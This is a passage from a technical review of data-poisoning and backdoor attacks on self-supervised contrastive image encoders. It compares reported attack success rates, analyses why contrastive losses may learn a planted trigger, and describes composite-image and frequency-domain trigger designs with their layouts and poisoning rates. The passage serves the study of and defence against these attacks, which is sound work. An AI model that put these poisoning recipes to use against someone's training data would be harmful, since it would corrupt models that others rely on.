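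The number of false positives can change a lot even within one training run. Tejankar and colleagues tested a BYOL encoder every 20 epochs with Rottweiler as the target. It had 73 false positives after 20 epochs, 3,145 after 60, 1,420 after 160 and 1,927 at the end. The low first figure counts slightly against the idea that the square is an easy feature that an encoder might learn early. But the attack also needs features that recognise Rottweilers, and accuracy on clean images was only 27% after 20 epochs.

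Other groups have repeated the attack. The table shows results on ImageNet-100, including those from *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

| Study | Poisoning rate | Method | Attack success rate | Rate with a clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | MoCo v2 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Saha and colleagues | 0.5% | BYOL | 29.1% | 0.3% |
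| Tejankar and colleagues | 0.5% | MoCo v2 | 14.2% | 0.7% |
| Tejankar and colleagues | 0.5% | BYOL | 42.0% | 0.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.5% | MoCo v2 | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1% | SimCLR | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1% | BYOL | 13.9% | 1.0% |

All of these rates are well above those of clean encoders, so the effect is real. But the two independent groups found a weaker effect than the original study did, even though Sun and colleagues used twice the poisoning rate. Both groups were proposing stronger attacks of their own. Both rows for Sun and colleagues come from a single target class, nautilus, which is a small sample given how much the classes differ. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller patch (40×40 pixels). They describe the original attack as succeeding less than 10% of the time, which is true of MoCo v2 but not of BYOL or MSF.

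Sun and colleagues think the part of training that keeps the features of different images apart hinders a fixed trigger. Because poisoned images also differ from one another, training spreads their features apart too, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

Results on CIFAR-10 are just as uneven. Tejankar and colleagues put an 8×8 square on about 250 of the 5,000 airplanes, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. BYOL then classified 6,187 of the 9,000 triggered test images from other classes as airplanes (69%), compared with 741 (8%) for a clean encoder. Their square has sixteen times the area of the one Huang and colleagues used. Dai and colleagues targeted trucks at a poisoning rate of 1% and got success rates from about 13% for MoCo v2 to 39% for BYOL. They put chance at about 10%. Their attack did no better than chance on ImageNet-100, but they kept the patch at a fixed size,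 which made it tiny on the larger images, so this result does not test the 50×50 square.

Dai and colleagues also measured the features directly, using CIFAR-10 images from classes other than the target. They compared how similar the images' features were to each other, on average, before and after adding the trigger. In encoders trained on the poisoned data, the trigger raised the average cosine similarity by 0.05 to 0.16, depending on the method. For each method, this was more than twice the rise in any of three encoders trained on other data sets without the trigger, though an encoder trained on clean CIFAR-10 images would have been a better comparison. The gap appeared even with MoCo v2, where the attack barely worked, which suggests that this encoder had also learned something about the trigger.

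## Why a contrastive loss can favour an easy repeated pattern

Saha and colleagues think the square works because it gives the encoder an easy way to match views. The same explanation applies to patterns that no attacker added. An encoder can lower a contrastive loss by using any feature that two views of an image share and most other images lack, even if the feature is unrelated to the object in the picture. If the feature is also easy to detect, the encoder may rely on it and neglect harder ones, an effect researchers call feature suppression.

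The SimCLR loss for a positive pair splits into two terms, a split that Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, use to study the problem:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}{\tau} + \log \sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)$$

The first term of the loss pulls the two views of an image together, and the second pushes other views away. A black border around every image would help with the first term but not the second, because all images have it. A detail that appears in only one of the two crops could help with the second term but would hurt the first. A trigger that survives cropping can help with both, but only for the images that carry it.

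### An idealised calculation

How much the trigger helps one of these images depends on how many others carry it. Take a batch of 512 images (1,024 views) and a temperature of 0.1, and suppose that the encoder has learned only one feature. Two views have similarity 1 if they share that feature and 0 if they don't. If a share $r$ of the images in the batch carry it, the loss for each of their views is

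$$\ell = \ln\left[(1024r - 1) + \frac{1024(1-r)}{e^{10}}\right]$$

Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the fraction is always below 0.05 and hardly matters. The rest is the number of views that the feature leaves as possible matches, including the correct one, so the loss is roughly the logarithm of that number.

| Only feature learned | Share of images with the same feature | Loss for an image that has it | Fall in the average loss over the batch |
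|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.9 | 0 |
| Trigger | 0.5% | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| Trigger | 5% | 3.9 | 0.15 |
| Trigger | 20% | 5.3 | 0.32 |
| Class, ten equal classes | 10% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Class, 100 equal classes | 1% | 2.2 | 4.7 |

A rare trigger identifies its carriers better than their class does, and a common trigger identifies them worse. The break-even point is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. (At a rate of 0.5%, the average batch has 2.56 poisoned images. Real batches have whole numbers of them, and the loss is 1.1 with two and 1.6 with three.)

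This isn't conclusive, because the trigger lowers the loss only on poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it lowers the average loss by just 0.03 (last column), while a ten-class feature lowers it by 2.3. As the rate rises, the trigger lowers the loss less on each poisoned image but does so on more images, and the average reduction grows until about 37% of images carry the trigger. This is at least consistent with the attack of Saha and colleagues, which got stronger as they raised the rate from 0.05% to 1%.

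The calculation also leaves out everything else that an encoder learns. Breed, pose and background help to match two views of a dog. If these features are already enough to match the views well, as in the earlier example with a loss of 0.29, a detector for the square can't lower the loss much further.

Augmentation may also remove the trigger. Suppose the poisoning rate is 0.5% and one view of a poisoned image loses the square, while the other view and all other poisoned images keep it. An encoder that relies on the square will then match the view that still has it to the wrong images, and the loss for that view rises to about 11.2, well above the 6.9 for an encoder that has learned nothing. This fits the control experiment in which Saha and colleagues put the square in only one view of each pair and the attack nearly disappeared.

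### Experiments with competing features

Chen, Luo and Li built images in which they could control the competition between features. In one data set, they put copies of a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection at nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph before augmentation. As they increased the number of different digit images, a linear classifier on SimCLR features got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. A network trained with labels recognised the objects about equally well throughout.

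This agrees with the calculation, because the more digit images there are, the fewer photographs share each one. But the experiment is an imperfect model of a backdoor. Every photograph had a digit, and the digits did the most damage when there were many different ones, whereas an attacker usually adds one pattern to a small share of the images.

Chen, Luo and Li added channels of random bits to each image, alongside the red, green and blue ones, and did not augment them. A few bits spoiled the features on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the picture completely. They attribute this to the second term of the loss, which soon stops improving because nine bits can give each image in a batch of 512 its own code, and each further bit is useful only if the batch doubles in size.

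By the same measure, a trigger on 0.5% of images carries about 0.05 bits of information per image on average, compared with 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes. An encoder can't use the trigger to tell most images apart, so it still needs its other features. This may be why poisoning didn't change accuracy on clean images in Saha and colleagues' experiments. The encoder could still suppress the ordinary content of the poisoned images, where the trigger is much more informative.

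A contrastive loss can also favour other features over the trigger. In a third test, Chen, Luo and Li put two digits on a 112×112-pixel canvas, one always 20×20 pixels and the other between 20×20 and 80×80. With a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR features gave 98.7% accuracy on both digits when they were the same size. When the second digit measured 60×60, accuracy on the small one fell to 24.9%, not far above the 16.6% of an untrained network. With supervised training, accuracy on the small digit was still 99.1%.

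The small digit covers about 3% of the canvas, slightly less than the 5% covered by Saha and colleagues' square. It was still easy to recognise when the larger digit covered 13% of the canvas, but not when it covered 29%, and the main object in an ImageNet photograph can easily be larger than that. But the square should be easier to learn than a handwritten digit, because it looks much the same on every poisoned image, while handwritten digits vary. The test is a good reason to doubt that a contrastive loss will favour every small pattern, but it isn't enough to predict what happens with a particular trigger.

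*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports a similar imbalance for SimCLR and MoCo v2. The images combined MNIST digits with CIFAR pictures, and the features of both methods gave high accuracy on the digits but lower accuracy on the pictures.

### Why a lower loss doesn't prevent suppression

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that, in an idealised case, minimising the loss does not guarantee that an encoder uses all the features. They assume that an image has several independent features, each spread uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, and they let the number of negatives go to infinity. Then, for any one feature, an encoder that ignores it and another that distinguishes its values can both reach the lowest possible loss.

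This happens because a single uniformly spread feature is enough to satisfy the loss. It is the same in both views of an image, and it spreads different images evenly over the sphere. A trigger that is either present or absent isn't uniformly spread, so the result doesn't directly show whether an encoder will learn it. The result does show that a low contrastive loss doesn't guarantee that the features describe the objects.

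Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising colour but worse at recognising shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with MNIST digits, those with a lower loss tended to recognise digits better and objects worse.

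The temperature changed which features the encoder learned best. High temperatures gave good results on colour and poor ones on shape and texture, while low temperatures did the reverse. Robinson and colleagues explain this with a second theorem. If an image and all its negatives share some features, the encoder that minimises the loss ignores those features and uses the others. A low temperature has a similar effect because it puts more weight on the negatives most similar to the image.

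When a trigger is repeated, poisoned images in the same batch are similar negatives for each other. The square separates them from the clean images but can't separate one poisoned dog from another, so the encoder still needs features of the dogs themselves to match their views. Sun and colleagues made the related argument that spreading poisoned images apart weakens a fixed trigger.

Feature suppression remains an active research problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace the SimCLR loss with one that compares the variation between images with the variation between views of the same image. They report better results than self-supervised baselines on simulated data and in diagnosing a form of leukaemia. However, they define suppression broadly, as any case where a linear readout of the encoder's output fails to perfectly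 recover at least one feature on a chosen list, which must be true of most encoders if the list is long.

### The simplicity-bias theorem

If several encoders reach the same loss, the training algorithm determines which one the user gets. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect in a simplified model. Each image has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one irrelevant feature, such as a grass or forest background. The irrelevant feature is drawn at random from $K-2$ possibilities, so there are $K$ features in all. Each feature has a strength $\phi_k$ and its own direction in the input, at right angles to the others. Augmentation changes the noise but not the features.

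The encoder is linear, $f(x) = Wx + b$, with $p$ outputs. In place of the SimCLR loss, Xue and colleagues use the spectral contrastive loss, which is easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ are views of the same image, and $x^-$ is a view drawn from the whole data set. The theorem also assumes that the data are balanced, the noise is small for the number of samples, and the number of input dimensions is much larger than the square of the number of views in the data set.

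When $p \leq K$, the output is too small for all the features. The class feature has variance $\phi_1^2$ and the subclass feature has variance $\phi_2^2$. An irrelevant feature appears on only one image in $K-2$, so its variance is its squared strength divided by $K-2$. If the class feature's variance is not among the $p$ largest of the $K+1$ numbers made up of these $K$ variances and 1, then with high probability some encoder with the lowest possible loss learns the class, but the lowest-loss encoder with the smallest weights overall ignores the class completely.

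The theorem doesn't prove that training finds this simplest encoder. Xue and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends towards simple solutions, and in their simulations of the linear model, the class feature was suppressed once another feature had higher variance. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about the exact bias of gradient descent in such problems.

The division by $K-2$ is the important part for a backdoor. With 200 possible irrelevant features, each appears on 0.5% of the images and needs about 14 times the strength of the class feature to have the same variance. Rarity is therefore a disadvantage here, even though it made the trigger more useful to each poisoned image in the earlier calculation. The variance measures how much a feature helps across the whole data set, so it corresponds more closely to the small fall in average loss. When space in the features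 is limited, a weak and rare trigger should be among the first things lost.

A second theorem describes a case in which the simplest encoder ignores the class however many outputs it has. In that case, there are so many possible irrelevant features that almost every image has its own, and augmentation disturbs the class feature but preserves the irrelevant ones. This is closer to the experiment with many random bits than to a backdoor, because a trigger isn't unique to one image.

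### Shortcuts in ordinary images

These models and data sets are artificial, but encoders also learn irrelevant patterns that nobody planted. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for cases in which an encoder correctly gives two images similar features, but for the wrong reason. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.) Their method traces the similarity of two images back to the parts of each that produced it.

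For ImageNet photographs of fish, the similarity often came from people in the picture rather than the fish, both with SimCLR and with Barlow Twins, another method that matches two views. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to cropping, because a person in the centre tends to appear in both crops, which is enough to match them. When they tested classifiers only on fish photographs with people in them, and balanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. With supervised training, it fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%.

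Another result from the same study weakens the idea that encoders learn any repeated pattern. CLIP, which learns from captions, relied on a logo in the corner of some photographs of garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every truck picture lowered CLIP's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR's accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 74.5%, and Barlow Twins' stayed at 80.2%. A corner logo is much more like a trigger than a person is, yet these two methods, which learned from images alone, hardly used it. Possible reasons for the difference are that captions can make text in a picture useful and that crops may often cut off a corner.

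Cameras and image software leave fainter patterns. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 encoders by training a linear classifier on their features to predict details such as the level of JPEG compression. The best models trained on captions exceeded 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing. Self-supervised models generally did worst, and the experiments suggest this is because of their stronger augmentation.

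They were still somewhat sensitive, however. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these traces still help self-supervised encoders match views of the same image. This is plausible, but the paper's controlled experiments used labels or captions, so they did not test it.

In medicine, the repeated pattern may come from a hospital's stains and scanners. *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used features from UNI, a self-supervised model for tissue images, to predict which of 12 institutions had supplied images of lung tissue. The predictions were right 71.7% of the time. In a similar test on breast tissue, correcting for differences in staining reduced accuracy from 67.5% to 50.0%, so colour was only part of the pattern. These results show learning only in the weakest sense, which is that the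 features contain the information.

### Noise that spoils contrastive features

An attacker can also design a pattern specifically to exploit view matching. He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, did this to make the encoder useless in general, with no trigger at test time. They add noise $\delta(x)$ to each training image and choose it together with an encoder $f_\theta$:

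$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\, \{x_i + \delta(x_i)\}\big)\right], \qquad \lVert\delta(x)\rVert_\infty \leq \frac{8}{255}$$

The limit keeps the change to each pixel below about 3% of its range. The noise lowers the contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$, so the encoder can do well on its training task without learning much about the pictures. The program alternates between improving the encoder and improving the noise, and it accounts for the augmentations so that the noise still works on augmented pictures.

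Adding this noise to every CIFAR-10 training image reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR features from 91.8% to 44.9%. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 90.4%. Two views of a noisy image had almost identical features, while those of a clean image could be far apart, because the encoder had learned to match the noise instead of the pictures.

The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. The table compares SimCLR trained on the full mixture with SimCLR trained on only the clean part.

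| Share of images with noise | Accuracy, trained on all images | Accuracy, trained on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

At 20%, the noisy images did no more harm than leaving them out. That doesn't rule out a backdoor at lower rates, because a backdoor doesn't have to damage the features of clean images.

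In this version each image has its own noise, so no noise pattern repeats across images. He, Zha and Katabi also made a version with one noise pattern per class, which is closer to a trigger because thousands of images share each pattern. This second version reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 68.0%, but adding a little random noise as an extra augmentation brought accuracy back to 90.3%, so the repeated pattern was quite fragile. The same augmentation raised accuracy only to 54.1% when each image had its own noise.

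Earlier noise attacks, designed for supervised learning, had much less effect on contrastive learning. One of them, unlearnable examples, cut a supervised classifier's accuracy to 19.9% but left SimCLR's at 91.3%. Noise of this kind tends to cluster by class, so it works well as a shortcut for predicting labels. It is less useful for contrastive learning, which matches views of the same image, because a pattern shared by a whole CIFAR-10 class identifies an image only as far as its class. Augmentation may also remove the pattern.

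## Whether the trigger must be concentrated on one class

Most of the attacks that Huang and colleagues tested spread the trigger over many classes, while Saha and colleagues put it on only one. This difference explains much of their disagreement, but an encoder could learn to detect the trigger in either case.

### A trigger on random images

Saha and colleagues also tried their attack without a target class. They pasted the square onto 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images (about 6,500), chosen at random from all classes, and trained MoCo v2 on the full set. They repeated this with five different squares, again training the classifier head on 1% of the labels. Accuracy on triggered images averaged 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder. Accuracy on images without the square hardly changed (49.4%, compared with 50.3% for the clean encoder).

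The results vary widely between the squares, which the average does not show. The table compares the random version with the targeted attack, in which the same five squares appeared on half the images in one class, or 0.5% of the dataset. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between a clean encoder's accuracy on triggered images and a poisoned encoder's.

| Square, named after its class in the targeted attack | Drop with the square on random images (5%) | Drop with the square on one class (0.5%) |
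|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 15.9 | 11.3 |
| Ambulance | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Laptop | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Pirate ship | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Average | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The Rottweiler square did the most damage in both experiments and the ambulance square did the least. So some of the variation in the main results probably comes from the squares rather than the classes.

Saha and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as much smaller in the random version than in the targeted attack. That is true when the targeted attack's poisoning rate is 1%, where accuracy on triggered images fell to 31.8%. When its rate is 0.5%, the two drops are about the same size, although the targeted attack needed only a tenth as many poisoned images as the random version.

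They expected no particular class to attract the triggered images, but did not report false positives by class. With the Rottweiler square, the poisoned encoder led to about 790 more errors than the clean one on the 5,000 triggered images. The drop in accuracy would be the same whether those errors were spread evenly, at about eight per class, or all fell in one class, which would give the attacker an accidental backdoor with a success rate of about 16%.

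In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024), putting the trigger on randomly chosen images gave attack success rates of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and mostly about 1% on ImageNet-100, which is what random guessing would give.

The answer depends on what "learning the trigger" means. The drop in accuracy suggests that the encoder learns to detect a scattered trigger, at least with some squares, since a clean encoder was less affected by the same squares. The ambulance square caused no drop, but the encoder may still have detected it, because the features could record a square in a way that does not affect the head's output. However, the triggered images did not collapse into one tight cluster. If they had, the head would have given nearly all of them the same label, and accuracy would have been about 1%, but even with the Rottweiler square it was 30.6%. A looser grouping is still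 possible, in which the square shifts all images in the same direction but leaves trucks nearer to other trucks than to frogs.

A trigger scattered across classes does not push the encoder to group triggered images with the target class. The BadNets, Blended and WaNet experiments of Huang and colleagues are therefore good evidence that discarding labels blocks dirty-label attacks, but they hardly test whether an encoder learns a repeated pattern.

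### Similar images instead of a single class

The attacker needs similar images to poison, though they need not form exactly one class. The attacker in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* has no labels, so it finds similar images either by clustering the data or by using a selection rule based on the contrastive loss. Both methods worked much better than random selection, and the contrastive rule usually worked best. Against SimCLR, its attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate achieved with labels.

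The experiment in which Saha and colleagues spread the square over ten kinds of cat also fits this. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% on the full ImageNet, the model classified 1,538 triggered images as Egyptian cats, 608 as tabby cats and 561 as tiger cats. When they put the square on every Rottweiler instead, at the same poisoning rate, the model classified 1,013 triggered images as Rottweilers. Only a tenth of the Egyptian cats carried the square, so the other marked cats must have helped, unless Egyptian cats were an easy target. With only one run of each experiment, it is hard to be sure.

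### The label-consistent attack

A backdoor attack can fail even when its trigger is concentrated on one class. In the label-consistent attack, the square appears on 1,250 of the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10 and on nothing else. The trigger is as concentrated as in the attack by Saha and colleagues, and the poisoning rate is five times theirs. Yet Huang and colleagues report that the poisoned images did not cluster together under SimCLR. The attack succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time against a head trained on the frozen features.

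They again point to the adversarial perturbation. They argue that perturbed cats resemble other classes to a network, so the encoder spreads them out much as it would spread real trucks and frogs. If so, the perturbation has turned a concentrated trigger into a scattered one. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their main finding that poisoned images lie close to their true class. By that finding, most of the perturbed cats should lie among other cats, not among other classes.

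Filtering results from Huang and colleagues allow a rough check of whether the encoder still represents perturbed cats as cats. They ranked the images labelled "cat" by their loss under the head. Perturbed cats should dominate the top of this ranking if the encoder represents them like other animals or vehicles. They made up 43% of the 375 images with the highest loss and 33% of the top 2,250, compared with 25% of the whole class. For BadNets, where the poisoned images show other things, the shares were 100% and 70%. The perturbation therefore seems to make the images a little less like cats, but not nearly enough to spread most of them among other classes.

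In the same ranking, cats with the square had somewhat higher losses than clean cats, which suggests that the encoder barely learned the square. Only cats carried it, so if the encoder had detected it well, the head could have used it to recognise those cats, and their losses would have been unusually low.

The ranking also makes the defense's filter look less precise than it did earlier, when only 13 of these poisoned images remained in the trusted half of the training set. About 520 of the poisoned images were among the 2,750 cats with the lowest loss. The filter compares losses across all classes, and cats are hard to recognise in CIFAR-10, so it probably rejected many clean cats too.

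A simpler explanation is that the trigger was too small. It covers four pixels, or 0.4% of the image, so cropping and blurring could easily remove it. Huang and colleagues found that the size and position of the square made little difference, but they tested this only with BadNets and up to 4×4 pixels. BadNets scatters the trigger across classes, so even a larger square probably would not link the trigger to the target class.

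A larger square can backdoor SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, repeated Saha and colleagues' attack with an 8×8 square on about 2,500 images of one class, and it succeeded 69.2% of the time. (They give the poisoning rate as 0.5%, but 2,500 of 50,000 images is 5%.) However, they used twice as many poisoned images and no adversarial perturbation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the square's size.

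The size of the square still seems the better explanation. The perturbation had only a modest effect on the ranking, and if it makes a cat's ordinary features less reliable, the encoder should rely more on the square to match views. But the perturbation could also weaken the link between the square and clean cats. Testing the 2×2 square on unperturbed cats and a larger square on perturbed cats would help settle this, but Huang and colleagues report neither experiment.

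The length of training might also matter, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that Zhang and colleagues' composite-image attack often became less successful after the first 50 to 100 epochs, and the encoder in Huang and colleagues' t-SNE plot had trained for 1,000. But the encoder that gave the success rate of 5% to 6% had trained for only 100 epochs, on a smaller data set.

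### Placing the trigger next to the target

An attacker can also build the link between the trigger and the target into the images more deliberately. Zhang and colleagues do this with composite images, in which random crops can separate the trigger from the target object. Three attacks use cropping this way but differ in what they put next to the target.

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) uses no trigger. The attacker wants one particular image, such as a photograph of a stop sign, to be misclassified as a target class, such as speed limit signs. The attacker joins this image to each of up to 50 different pictures from the target class, either side by side or one above the other. If one crop of a joined image falls on the stop sign and the other on the speed limit sign, the encoder learns to give the two similar features.

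Liu and colleagues added 500 such images to CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 1%. They trained SimCLR on the poisoned data and then trained heads for three other data sets. Each success rate is rough because it comes from ten trials with one chosen image each.

| Data set for the head | PoisonedEncoder | Interpolation Consistency Poisoning | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten kinds of object) | 80% | 50% | 10% |
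| Facemask (mask or no mask) | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 50% | 20% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues adapted the two older attacks from other kinds of training. Interpolation Consistency Poisoning blends the two images instead of placing them side by side, and Witches' Brew optimises small changes to the poisoned images. The attacks rank in the same order when measured by the average cosine similarity between the features of the chosen image and those of the attacker's pictures of the target class. This was 0.18 without an attack, 0.26 with Witches' Brew, 0.46 with Interpolation Consistency Poisoning and 0.69 with PoisonedEncoder.

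This shows that cropping can link two unrelated images, but not that an encoder will extend the link to new images containing a small trigger pattern. CorruptEncoder, a composite-image attack by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether it will. The attacker cuts an object out of one of just three pictures of the target class, pastes it onto an unrelated background and puts the trigger elsewhere on that background. Cutting out the object keeps the encoder from linking the trigger to the object's original surroundings.

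Zhang and colleagues worked out the best layout by maximising the chance that two crops separate the object from the trigger:

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Here $s$ is the side length of a square crop and $S$ is the largest possible side length. $p_1(s)$ is the probability that a crop lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ is the probability that it contains the whole trigger and none of the object. The best layout places the object at one end of a background that is about twice as long as the object and no wider, with the trigger in the middle of the empty half.

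Even then, clean separations are uncommon. For an object 200 pixels across and a 40-pixel trigger, the formula gives a probability of about 2.2%, or 4.5% if either crop may be the one with the trigger. At the higher rate, each poisoned image produces about nine clean separations over 200 epochs. The encoder may also learn from crops that only partly separate the two, which the formula doesn't count.

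Random cropping is essential to this attack. On a second set of 100 ImageNet classes, removing it reduced attack success from 89.9% to 2.0%, while removing all the other augmentations left attack success at 69.3%. But training without cropping also nearly halved accuracy on clean images, from 60.8% to 32.4%.

The attack can still fail if the head misclassifies the attacker's few objects, because the trigger is linked to those objects, not directly to the class. An improved version, CorruptEncoder+, therefore also joins pictures of the target class to each other. On a data set of cat and dog breeds, this raised attack success from 72.1% to 93.6%.

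Noisy Alignment, an attack by Chen, Gui and colleagues, addresses a different weakness. At test time the trigger appears on a picture of something outside the target class, such as a panda, whose features may outweigh the trigger. During training, the attacker therefore puts the trigger in the middle of a panda picture and places that picture directly beside one from the target class. When one crop contains the triggered part of the panda picture and the other falls on the target picture, the encoder can match the two crops only by ignoring the panda.

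The geometry is simple. Let $u$ be the features of the target picture, scaled to length 1, and $v$ those of the triggered panda. Split $v$ into a part of length $\alpha$ along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}$$

Training can raise the similarity by increasing $\alpha$ or by shrinking the remainder, which includes whatever still identifies the panda. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder's length raises the similarity to 0.83.

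This attack shows most clearly that the picture carrying the trigger does not have to belong to the target class. The trigger can be placed on pictures of pandas and trees, as in dirty-label poisoning, provided the target class appears in the same training image.

Two of the groups measured the attack success shown in the table, using MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues added a trigger to PoisonedEncoder to compare it with the other attacks.

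| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Chen, Gui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger pasted onto target-class images (Saha and colleagues) | 5.5% | 50.9% |
| PoisonedEncoder with a trigger | 76.7% | – |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 55.1% (CorruptEncoder+) |
| Noisy Alignment | – | 84.8% |

Each group found that its own attack worked best, and their figures for the other attacks differ greatly. Chen, Gui and colleagues used a larger trigger, trained for 300 epochs instead of 200 and normalised the features before training the head. They also measured success at the end of training, by which time CorruptEncoder had often weakened. Their figure for the simple patch was higher, even though this makes their own improvement look smaller. Noisy Alignment also had an advantage over CorruptEncoder because it used about 650 pictures of the target class instead of a handful of objects.

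Deliberate pairing did not always help. In Chen, Gui and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100 with BYOL, the simple patch succeeded 70.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for Noisy Alignment and 20.4% for CorruptEncoder+. When they trained a supervised classifier on the images with the simple patch, leaving the labels correct, the attack succeeded 24.8% of the time, less than with any of the four self-supervised methods they tested (33.9% to 70.2%). Training without labels therefore made the backdoor stronger for a trigger concentrated on one class of ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, however, the supervised classifier was more vulnerable, at 80.9% compared with 40.1% to 69.2% for the self-supervised methods.

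## Whether the trigger survives the augmentations

Concentrating a trigger on one class can help an attacker only if the trigger reaches the encoder during training. Huang and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because SimCLR's augmentations damage it too badly. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored image, so every augmentation acts on it. At test time, the encoder normally receives the whole image with the trigger intact.

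Saha and colleagues found that their attack almost stopped working when only one view of each pair contained the trigger square. The attack's success therefore depends on how often both views keep the trigger.

### What each augmentation does

Cropping is the main threat to a small patch. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) uses crops that cover 20% to 100% of the image and resizes them to full size. If the crops are square and the image is 32×32 pixels, a 5×5 patch in the corner survives whole in only about 8% of views. Both views of an image keep it about 0.6% of the time. Pairs where only one view keeps it are over 20 times as common, and they train the encoder to ignore it.

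A patch in the centre does much better, surviving whole in about 93% of views and 87% of pairs. For a patch at a random position, the figures are about 56% of views and at least 31% of pairs. (These figures don't count crops that keep only part of the patch.)

Colour distortion and greyscale conversion change a patch's colours but usually leave its shape and its pattern of light and dark. Blur removes fine detail, so it damages small patches more. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves about 47% of the contrast at the centre of a plain 2×2 square and about 98% at the centre of a 5×5 square.

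If the trigger is a faint picture blended into the whole image, every crop contains part of it, but two crops may contain different parts. If the picture is Hello Kitty, one crop may contain an ear and the other a foot, which gives the encoder little to match. A wave that repeats across the image doesn't have this problem, because any two crops contain it. Enlarging a crop stretches the wave, though, so the encoder has to recognise it at different wavelengths.

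### A trigger in every crop

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, Yue, Lv and colleagues (2022) argued that a trigger covering the whole image is easier to learn without labels because the model processes it together with the image's own features. Li and colleagues, who also measured entanglement, designed the CTRL attack around such a trigger.

CTRL separates an image into one channel for brightness and two for colour, then uses a discrete cosine transform to express each colour channel as a sum of waves. The attacker strengthens two of these waves and converts the result back to an ordinary image. On a CIFAR-10 image, the two waves repeat roughly every four and every two pixels. People are less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness, so the trigger is hard to see.

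The trigger that Li and colleagues describe as resistant to augmentation survives cropping but not greyscale conversion, which discards the two colour channels that contain it. They applied greyscale to 20% of views, so both views should keep their colour in about 64% of pairs. That is still about a hundred times the figure for an intact patch in the corner.

They added the trigger to images of the target class, 1% of the training set, and trained encoders with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam (the last two use no negatives). They then trained the classifier head on 50 clean, correctly labelled images per class. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with a small patch, placed either at random or always in the lower right corner.

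| Data set and trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, patch at random positions | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, patch in the corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean encoder | 9.9% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
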